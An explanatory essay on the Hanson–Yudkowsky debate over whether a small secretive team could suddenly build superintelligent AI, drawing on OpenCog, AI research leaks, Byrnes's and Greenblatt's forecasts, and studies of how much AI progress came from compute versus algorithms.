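If outside contributors matter so much, OpenCog's open-source code should have given it an advantage over the other AGI projects. Google paid students to work on it through its Summer of Code program. It is unclear how many people contributed over the years, but the project never attracted anything like the thousands who have worked on PyTorch. It also failed to win over critics of Yudkowsky's institute. He complained in 2008 that they had refused to support the institute because it developed no code, and that nothing changed when it began to back OpenCog.

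Publishing OpenCog's code was not enough, because Hanson's mechanism depends on users. Programmers improve PyTorch because they need it for their own work, and they can tell within hours whether a change makes their network train faster. OpenCog was unfinished, and few people relied on it. Contributors who improved a module had no quick way to tell whether the whole system had become more intelligent, and users were not reporting thousands of small faults.

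OpenCog also represented knowledge in its own way, so it could not easily absorb other researchers' improvements to neural networks. It was open to contributors but still used what Hanson would call an odd standard.

Yudkowsky would explain OpenCog's failure more simply, by saying that the design lacked the necessary insight and that more contributors would only have produced more of the wrong code. OpenCog's record doesn't rule this out. PyTorch gained its large community after neural networks had started to beat other methods, so its example is evidence that contributors gather around a method that works, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have found one. OpenCog is a fair test of whether open code alone can rescue an AGI project, but we can learn little from it about what a large community of users could have done.

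### Secrecy, leaks and rediscovery

The sharing that proved Hanson right has become less common among leading AI companies. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size and much of how it was built. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that year that Google had told its AI researchers to publish only after their work had gone into products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

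At Jane Street, Hanson had argued that companies leak information even when they prefer not to. A software firm that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that some of its secrets will leave with its employees, because other firms' secrets will arrive the same way. Yudkowsky called this a lesser form of publication. He saw plenty of published and proprietary research, but no groups of companies that traded discoveries only with one another.

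Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about governments. Hanson thought secrecy made sense for a technology with a strong and immediate military use, especially in wartime, but that countries otherwise usually gain more by sharing. Yudkowsky replied that similar economic reasoning would show that wars never happen.

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. Recent AI research seems to leak at least as fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming tests, and published its weights and a detailed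 account of its training. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar method the same week.

OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so some of this may have been copying. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, and two companies reached nearly the same method at the same time. OpenAI had already announced that long reasoning worked, and these results suggest that anyone who knew this could have found the method.

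A broader measure is how long the best models with public weights take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that this took about three months on average. That figure reflects the combined effect of leaks, copying, rediscovery and heavy spending, so it doesn't measure how fast any single idea spreads. It also leaves out the time a laboratory uses a new model internally before releasing it.

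These examples involve companies with many employees and public products. A small team could be much harder to copy because it has few people to hire away, and if it sells nothing, rivals can't train on its outputs or learn from its announcements what works. Yudkowsky joked about this kind of secrecy at Jane Street, saying his institute was "not planning to have any windows in the basement". But such a secretive team also gives up the users and outside builders who would find its mistakes, and rivals can still reach the same idea by reading the same published papers.

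## The reply that the teams lacked the key insight

A small team can stay ahead of large rivals only if it knows something important that they don't. Yudkowsky's main reply to the record of the 2000s is that none of the teams had such knowledge. They were trying to build a mind without understanding how minds work, so nobody can judge from their failures what a team with the key insight could do.

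### Alchemists and wrong numbers

Yudkowsky made this case most fully in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), which compared AI researchers to alchemists. He discussed five popular plans for building AI: running the best available neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the brain, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet once it grew complex enough, expecting it to emerge from a huge store of common-sense facts, copying the brain piece by piece, and evolving an AI the way nature had evolved people. He thought all five let people believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works, which he compared to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". One man he knew insisted that AI would arrive as soon as somebody was willing to spend a quadrillion dollars on it.

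Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers could not explain, step by step, why their programs should become intelligent, just as an alchemist could not have explained why a recipe should produce gold. He thought this was as true of people who built neural networks as of people who wrote logical rules. Alchemists had failed for a long time, but chemistry became much easier once scientists understood atoms and molecules.

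But the comparison also supports the skeptics. Chemists learned to make dyes, drugs and plastics, but they also learned that no mixture of acids and metals will turn lead into gold. A better understanding of intelligence might show that intelligence requires a mass of detail, as Hanson suspected, and that no small team can assemble it all.

Yudkowsky's second analogy, a phone number with one wrong digit, explains why a team might have nothing to show even if it was close. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* describes two uses of it. The first is about human values. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach a person who is 90% like him. The second is about ability. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they do no abstract science. A team could likewise get nine out of ten parts of a design right and still have a program that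 does nothing impressive.

If ability works like this, the lack of near misses in the public record is no longer evidence against the small-team view, because a team one part short of success would look much like a team nine parts short, even to its own members and investors.

Apes are a less clear-cut example than phone numbers. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother. Kanzi never became a scientist, but he learned far more than the researchers expected, so having most of the design seems to have given him at least some of the ability. Hanson thought that people could find plenty of work for chimpanzees if chimpanzees would take orders, and that chimpanzees might lag more in social skills than in intelligence.

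Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, raised another difficulty in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. In his view, the human genome ended up "teetering right on the edge", producing people who can do science but find it hard. He thought it would be a strange coincidence for evolution to have stopped there if one small improvement could carry a mind all the way from no science to superintelligence, so the edge could be only so sharp. Yudkowsky was sure that a capable enough mind can reach superintelligence. He was much less sure how sharp the final transition is, but saw no reason to rule out a very sharp one.

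### How many insights?

Yudkowsky's guess at Jane Street that about ten insights were missing was informal. He used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, which showed how to reason mathematically about cause and effect, as his unit. He then compared what a large encyclopedia of cognitive science seemed to explain with what it left unexplained, and asked how many more ideas the size of Pearl's would fill the gap. He was certain that the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand, and thought it was probably fewer than a hundred.

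He also argued from biology that the brain's design must be simpler than Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, he took at least 90% of that to be junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body. This limits the design only loosely, because 75 megabytes is still enough for tens of thousands of pages of text, which leaves room for far more than ten ideas. Hanson thought the brain held millions of algorithms.

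The total number of insights needed matters less to a small team than one might expect, because in Yudkowsky's scenario the team takes most of them from published research and adds only the last few. But its rivals read the same research. Suppose that nine of the ten insights are public, and that researchers elsewhere find a new one every five years on average. A team that discovers the tenth can expect to have it to itself for about five years. If the field grows and finds one a year, the expected lead falls to a year.

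These rates are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky's other figure, "one or two", suits his scenario better than ten. If AI needs only one more idea, a lucky team can go from obscurity to a working AI before anyone notices. If it needs ten, the field will probably find and publish several first, and each will attract more people to the search for the rest.

### What would count against the reply

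We can say that the alchemists lacked chemistry because chemistry now exists and anyone can look up what they didn't know. In 2008 nobody could look up what an AGI team didn't know about intelligence. Yudkowsky could attribute any team's failure to lacking the insight and any team's success to having found it. Unless there is some way to recognize the insight other than by success, the reply fits any record.

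*Above-Average AI Scientists*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, makes the problem harder. He wrote that people struggle to tell apart levels of ability above their own, and doubted that the best physicist in ancient Greece could have pictured Newton. If nobody can judge ability far above their own, a team that lacked the insight would not know it was missing, and might not recognize it in somebody else's work. The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's judgment of the other teams.

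He did suggest one test that doesn't depend on success. A team that understood intelligence should be able to say in advance which operations in its program would produce intelligent behavior, and why, without pointing to the human brain as proof that intelligence is possible.

Several of the teams thought they could give such an account. Pei Wang built NARS on his own definition of intelligence, and Numenta's founders started from a theory of the neocortex. Yudkowsky could answer that those theories were wrong, and he may well have been right. But the complaint would then be that nobody had a correct theory, rather than that the teams rushed ahead without one. The new complaint is harder to check and brings back the original problem.

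Yudkowsky's own institute is another awkward case. It gave up on building an AI early and spent the following years trying to understand the problem, so a rush to write code can't explain its lack of results. In December 2008 he wrote that he had worked out an elegant general theory of "Newcomb-like" decisions, in which someone predicts a person's choice before the person makes it, and he offered to write it up as a doctoral thesis. The theory may be a real insight, but nobody has turned it into a capable AI. Because the institute was small and worked mostly on safety, this is weak evidence about whether a key insight exists, but better evidence that a small group can look for one for many years without finding it.

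But if researchers had to understand intelligence before they could build it, as Yudkowsky held, then people who did not understand it should not have been able to produce general ability by training neural networks on bigger and bigger computers.

### A theory of intelligence or a way to learn

The claim that the teams lacked the key insight can mean that they had no theory of intelligence: nobody could explain what thinking is and why a given design would think. It can also mean that they had no workable way for a machine to learn. An engineer with a good theory would probably find a learning method, but one can also find a method by trial and error and understand why it works later, if at all.

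Later events fit much better with the view that the teams lacked a learning method. The alchemy essay opens with a man asking Yudkowsky whether his AI uses neural networks. "I think emphatically not," Yudkowsky answers. The man protests that neural networks solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that this ignorance cannot be what makes them work.

That reasoning is logically correct, but it was a poor guide to which method would succeed. Language models are neural networks, and their developers still can't fully explain how they work. Yudkowsky had put running neural networks on a supercomputer first in his list of big rocks. He conceded that two of the other plans, copying the brain and evolving an AI, would work eventually (although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon), but he did not concede this for neural networks.

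An older kind of AI shows why a learning method can do without a theory. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) recounts how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and wrote down the answers as hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. A neural network can learn some of that knowledge from examples, without anyone having to explain it. General methods that use a great deal of computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking by hand, a pattern the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "Bitter Lesson."

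Yudkowsky can still say that the teams of the 2000s lacked some ideas. The methods for training very large networks, including the transformer, were real inventions, and none of the six projects had them. But these methods show how to train a network efficiently, and unlike Pearl's work they explain little about how to reason. His other complaint about neural networks has held up better. He warned that people who don't know how their AI works have no grounds for predicting it will turn out well.

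His later defense was that general ability had arrived sooner, and from simpler designs, than he had argued in the debate with Hanson. He has a point about simplicity, because the basic design of a language model is much simpler than Webmind's collection of modules. Someone who expected about ten insights should find this less surprising than someone who expected thousands. But he had expected the design to be simple because its builders would understand intelligence deeply, and the builders of language models succeeded without that understanding.

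Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that Yudkowsky's record contains enough predictions to judge. He wasn't sure Yudkowsky had made many precise predictions he would stand behind, apart from what Christiano called the "insane pre-2002 predictions". Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky had made such precise predictions, they would look bad.

### Christiano's crowded field

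In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano gave a more general reason to doubt that a small team will find a decisive insight. A valuable, crowded field has few secrets that are both cheap to use and very powerful, because many people are looking for them and tend to find the best ones early. Most progress then comes from steady, expensive work, and before anyone builds an extremely good AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse.

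Suppose that a powerful idea exists and that each research group has a 1% chance of finding it. After ten groups have looked, there is a 90% chance that the idea is still undiscovered. After 500 groups, the chance is below 1%. The failures of the 2000s are therefore easier to excuse, because so few people were looking. By Voss's caricature, only one AI researcher in 625 was doing serious work on general intelligence with a good theory. But the small teams of the 2000s also had almost no competition, far less than later teams have had. They were looking when an insight within a small team's reach was most likely to be still undiscovered, and they didn't find one.

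The calculation assumes that the groups search independently. If all 500 are trying to improve the same kind of language model, they amount to far fewer than 500 independent searches for anything else, and an idea in a different part of the field could remain undiscovered for a long time.

Yudkowsky had long considered human institutions very inefficient at research, so he expected them to miss important ideas even when they were competing for a great deal of money. He also pointed to sudden jumps in the past, above all the rise of human intelligence. Christiano had answered that example in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could remain within easy reach for millions of years. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they are less likely to leave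 such gains untouched.

Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which either dies out or explodes, is harder to dismiss. It supports his view that a jump can be sudden. But turning the chain reaction into a bomb took the Manhattan Project, with more than 100,000 workers, so the example doesn't support the idea that a small team could make such a jump.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

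Despite Christiano's objection, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the safety of brain-like AI, still expects something close to the original scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become AGI. He expects somebody to discover a very different method, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that needs surprisingly little compute and little further work to reach superintelligence. He guesses that this will probably take 5 to 25 years.

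Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it starts out nearly random and learns almost everything. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

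This reply is better than "they lacked the insight" because it defines the insight by something other than a project's success. The cortex works by a physical process that neuroscientists can study, and a theory of that process is right or wrong whether or not anyone has built an AI.

Byrnes's estimates of the compute and research needed are extremely low. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human speed, and could train it from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the method does anything that looks like a step toward AGI, he expects it to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, assigns millions of person-years to the same gap.

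The difference arises because language models start by imitating people. This makes them useful quickly, but Byrnes thinks it also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's self-taught game programs did. He expects most of the difficulty to come early, before the system can use language or do useful intellectual work. An obstacle that could stop it later would probably have stopped it in that early stage, so it should pass human level easily. The rise from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence might take two years or happen within one training run.

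Byrnes's scenario does not depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on it, because an AI that is excellent at AI research will already be excellent at nearly everything else. Developers could then run it faster, make a million copies and let the copies share what they learn. So for Byrnes it matters little that none of the teams of the 2000s built a program that improved itself, since they had not built the highly capable AI that his scenario starts with.

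### Could such a method stay hidden?

Byrnes concedes to Christiano that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became famous in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, though no one had spent billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases. Neither invention gave its inventor anything like the power the small-team scenario requires.

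He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes said that it might have stayed unproved even if companies had spent billions on it, and that the eventual proof might still be elegant.

That example now counts partly against Byrnes's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the hypothesis. The computer-checked proof was 17.4 million lines long at first, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Byrnes was right that a problem can resist generations of experts and then be solved suddenly, and that a first proof can be far longer than necessary. But the breakthrough came with the help of a large company's language model, after enormous spending on such models.

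It also weakens another of his replies. Some critics expect language models to discover any new method themselves, in which case the large laboratories would get it first. Byrnes answered in 2025 that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools and search engines. A model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis is well beyond that. He also said he isn't sure it matters who finds the method, because he is worried about what happens afterward. That is reasonable if the question is whether a sudden takeoff is dangerous, but the small-team scenario depends heavily on who finds the method first.

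Christiano's side also objects that speed, copying and size could help an AI before it reaches human level, by making up for whatever it still does badly. It would then pass through the human range gradually, while everyone watched. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise would require an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

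For language models, the obvious obstacles are compute and data. Byrnes rules these out for his method because he expects it to need little of either, so this argument depends on his estimate of what it needs. He describes that estimate as a guess, based mostly on his opinions about what the brain computes. If he is wrong by a factor of a million, a brain-like AI would need a data center, and many obstacles would slow it down.

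Other critics doubted that the cortex holds a secret. One reader cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader added that several rival designs had matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the limit might apply to the whole approach. A third thought that the cortex and the transformer do much the same kind of thing, so language models mainly lack an equivalent of the older, deeper parts of the brain. If that is right, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts, and the companies that own the best language models would have a large head start.

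A critic in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that developers could also mix methods. Human brains don't learn by imitation the way language models do, but a brain-like program might well do better if developers also trained it on the best human data, with as much compute as the largest language models use. They could also combine an early, weak version with an existing language model. Either way, the new method would become useful before it was powerful, and its capabilities would rise more slowly and visibly.

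### A 3% chance

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes with an estimate. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, using less computing power than 32 H100s. Thirty-two of these Nvidia data-center chips cost roughly a million dollars in 2025. The team would also have to succeed before any larger and better-funded group creates powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of government rules.

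Greenblatt added that his 3% was not very stable, and that he would probably raise it slightly out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely. His figure is not directly comparable with the 2008 odds, because those covered a sudden rise in a project of any size, while his covers only a small team with a few chips and a two-week deadline.

He thought a sudden leap by somebody was more likely. He put the chance of a leap equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. Since a small team's two-week rise would presumably involve such a leap, his figures imply that at most about one leap in seven would come from a small team rising that quickly.

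Greenblatt thought events had counted against the original scenario without refuting it. Earlier, weaker AI attracted huge investment, which people who expected a gradual rise had predicted and people who expected a sudden one had little reason to predict. He put the likelihood ratio at about two to one in favor of the gradual view, which would lower a 10% belief in a sudden rise to about 5% and a 90% belief to about 82%. Someone who was confident in 2008 that the rise would be sudden could therefore still be fairly confident now, as Byrnes is.

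In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes kept his main prediction but changed how he described it. He used to say that language models would "plateau", but now thought this was the wrong word because they could keep improving at some things, as chess programs do. He admitted that they could do more than he would have guessed beforehand. But he still thought that they get most of their ability from imitation, and that they would struggle when they had to build new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years.

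To explain the difference, he imagined putting millions of language models in a sealed data center for thousands of years with no new human data. People started in a similar position and invented mathematics, science and a world economy. He thought the models would not, because they can't keep adding reliable new knowledge to their own weights. He acknowledged that this test is extreme, and nobody can run it. His 2025 essay proposed an easier test, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. A language model that did this would be strong evidence against his claim that language models are the wrong kind of program. No comparable result would count against the undiscovered method itself, because a brain-like shortcut could still exist after language models had reached AGI by a longer route.

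### If a new method arrives

Even if Byrnes is right about language models, a small team may not be the one to benefit. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) considered what would follow if AGI needed a new paradigm, meaning a new basic method. He wrote mainly for people who think this need makes AGI far off. He estimated the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has.

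In the rule's simplest form, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T / (T + t). Language models and the transformer date from 2017, so in 2026 T is nine. The chance of waiting more than another nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than another three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a comparable breakthrough within three years. For a breakthrough as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same formula gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

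Such a formula is a crude way to forecast discoveries, since it uses only one number and the result depends on which past events count as breakthroughs. It also assumes that one more breakthrough will be enough. Alexander treated his figures as an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI itself can increasingly help.

His view of what would happen next is a bigger problem for the small-team scenario. He thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and large laboratories have now done that scaling. As long as language models keep improving, the laboratories have little reason to risk switching to another method. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, then rapid progress with whichever one works. A small team's new method would be one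 more proposal for them to try, and any laboratory that believed in it could give it vastly more compute than its inventors could.

The small team would do better if its method needed hardly any compute, as Byrnes expects, or if nobody else took it seriously until it was too late. Byrnes thinks most AI companies ignore research on brain-like learning because it doesn't improve their language models. In the interview he compared language models to airplanes and the next method to a rocket. People who build airplanes may ignore the inventor of a heat shield because it is no use on an airplane.

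This reply was easier to believe when almost nobody was funding alternatives to scaling language models. By 2026, the news site Transformer reports, researchers were betting billions of dollars that scaling would not be enough. Some of that money may well go to the wrong ideas, as funding did in the 2000s, but competition to find a different method is growing too.

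## How much of AI progress came from big ideas, small ideas and compute

In 2011 Hanson gave new designs little credit for recent progress in AI, writing that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously". Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than bigger computers. Neither had much data, but researchers have since recorded how much compute went into thousands of AI models, so they can now estimate some of what the two men had to guess.

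### Effective compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums such as an addition or a multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Better algorithms improve it, and so does better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho explains how to combine efficiency with the size of the computer:

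effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one to reach the same result, a developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method does as well as one who uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so researchers compare the logarithms of the two factors' growth rates to find each one's share of the total growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and physical compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of that growth.

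Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would cut compute's share of progress to 41%. But his 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he admits that he might give a different answer on another day. Across that range, compute's share could be anywhere from 29% to 70%, so this simple calculation can't settle whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was closer.

The formula also treats the efficiency gain as a single number. If an idea helps large training runs more than small ones, a small team with little compute will gain less from it than a large lab will.

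### AlexNet and the transformer

AlexNet is the closest modern AI has come to the basement story. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered this neural network in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two gaming graphics cards, in less than a week. It got 15.3% of the test images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most researchers in the field had switched to neural networks.

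AlexNet used a kind of network that dated from the 1980s. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives most of the credit to its developers' decision to write the code for graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network than they could have otherwise. They also needed more than a million labeled photographs, which other researchers had collected with the help of thousands of paid workers. Hanson's description of old methods on cheaper hardware fits AlexNet well, though someone still had to see that the old method was worth the effort.

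The transformer was a newer idea, developed in 2017 by eight researchers, most of them at Google, to translate text. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer compares all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The team trained its best translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Three years later, OpenAI used about 14,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3, which had much the same design.

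Both groups were small enough for the small-team scenario, and each could run the experiment that proved its point. But neither could have turned its idea into today's AI with the machines it started on. The Toronto researchers sold their company to Google within months. The small-team scenario needs one group to find the idea and exploit it alone, and these cases support only the claim that a small group can find it.

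### One step that outweighed the rest

Ho et al. (2024) estimated that training a language model of a given quality took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible.

The researchers first replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older components, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most of the replacements less than doubled the compute needed. With all the tested improvements together, the modern network was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of network for text before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes the researchers could not test, such as better data,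 the total gain in efficiency stayed below a factor of 100.

To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each type improved with more compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. They estimated it at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets, then extended the trend to 2023 budgets.

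| Improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The better balance between model size and training text came from correcting an earlier recommendation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase the model and its training text together.

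The figure of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the total of 3,360, and better data or many untested small ideas might explain the gap. The figures for 2023 also depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest networks in the experiment had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Few researchers have ever tried to optimize large LSTMs, so with enough tuning, LSTMs might do better than this experiment suggests.

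If the estimates are roughly right, Yudkowsky was right that one idea can outweigh dozens of others. But the transformer's gains were much smaller in 2017 than in 2023, because developers first had to build the computers that made it so useful. When a big idea's gains grow with computing budgets, rivals have years to adopt it, which does not look much like a foom.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. If a developer trained the same transformer design every year with more and more compute, it would seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from using one old idea on larger computers.

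### Progress since the transformer

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, after the transformer's arrival. They trained new models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better text was worth a factor of 12 and better designs a factor of 3.7.

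The two gains overlapped here as well. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, compared with 44 times if the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 are multiplied.

Much of the work on data was the patient kind that Hanson had in mind. Engineers copied more of the web, removed duplicates, and trained programs to pick out the pages that help a model learn. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Very large networks tend to fail during training because numbers inside them explode or vanish, or because the machines run out of memory. Many inventions of those years mainly prevented these failures, so an experiment with small models shows little of their benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages too.

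For the best models of the day, compute seems to have mattered most. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80 to 90% of the top models' performance to compute.

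Further down the scale, though, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. The drop was almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Efficiency also varied widely between companies, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer.

That figure is less encouraging for small teams than it looks, because part of Microsoft's advantage probably came from larger models. Microsoft trained its Phi models on a great deal of text that larger models had written, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to build those larger models. Ho gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A team can save an enormous amount of compute this way, but only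 if someone else has already trained the teacher.

The data from Mertens and colleagues stop in March 2025, just as developers were changing how they used compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training, though such models cost more to run. Since early 2025, therefore, more of the progress has come from this big idea and less from growth in training compute.

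### What a basement team could see

If the best ideas show their value only at scale, a small team might find one and discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that an algorithm could do worse than others in small tests but better in large ones. Even OpenAI's 2020 advice about model size was wrong partly because the researchers based it on models that were too small.

Small tests can also give misleading results. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho suspects that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would have been a waste of time, so a researcher who tried it in 2019 might reasonably have given up, even though the same idea later greatly improved much larger models.

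This problem is serious, but a careful team can reduce it by training a new design at several small sizes and checking whether its lead widens. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage grow in experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, which a modern gaming card can do in a few hours. But the team would not know whether the trend continues at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate theirs by several orders of magnitude, and they already knew that large transformers work. A team with a new idea would not have that evidence, while a large laboratory could get it by running the bigger test.

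A team that trusts its idea may still lack the compute to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, once training compute runs short, better algorithms add nothing to an AI's capability until the team gets more compute. Real progress is less rigid, since some of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every size, although those gains were modest.

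The record may also underrepresent ideas that need little compute. For a decade, most well-funded researchers expected their computing power to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well with large amounts of compute. Fewer people were trying to get the most out of a small, fixed amount. Ho doubts that large gains of that kind are easy to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be stronger if thousands of people had been looking.

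### A mind on a 2008 desktop

In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer could run a roughly human-level mind. He was reacting to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that matching it would take a supercomputer. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's estimate was too high because the brain is badly designed for its job.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that neurons are slow. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran through about two billion steps. Anything the brain does in a second must therefore take no more than about a hundred steps in a row. He suspected that much of the brain's parallel machinery exists only to make up for this limit, and that a fast processor could get by with far less.

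The guess was about running a mind, which takes much less compute than training one. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a small modern model with four billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^9 operations per token. A 2008 desktop with one of the best graphics cards could do about 10^12 operations a second, which would be plenty. Memory would have been the tighter limit, because the computer would have to read the whole model, about two gigabytes when compressed, for each token. It could probably have produced a few tokens a second, about as fast as a person talks.

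A 2008 desktop could thus have run a model that can hold a conversation, had the model existed then. Models of that size can also translate and write short programs, but they are far less capable than the best ones. Running something close to the best requires newer hardware. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on standard tests. Such a card is about a hundred times as fast as its 2008 counterpart. As a guess about running a mind, Yudkowsky's estimate was too optimistic, but it no longer looks absurd.

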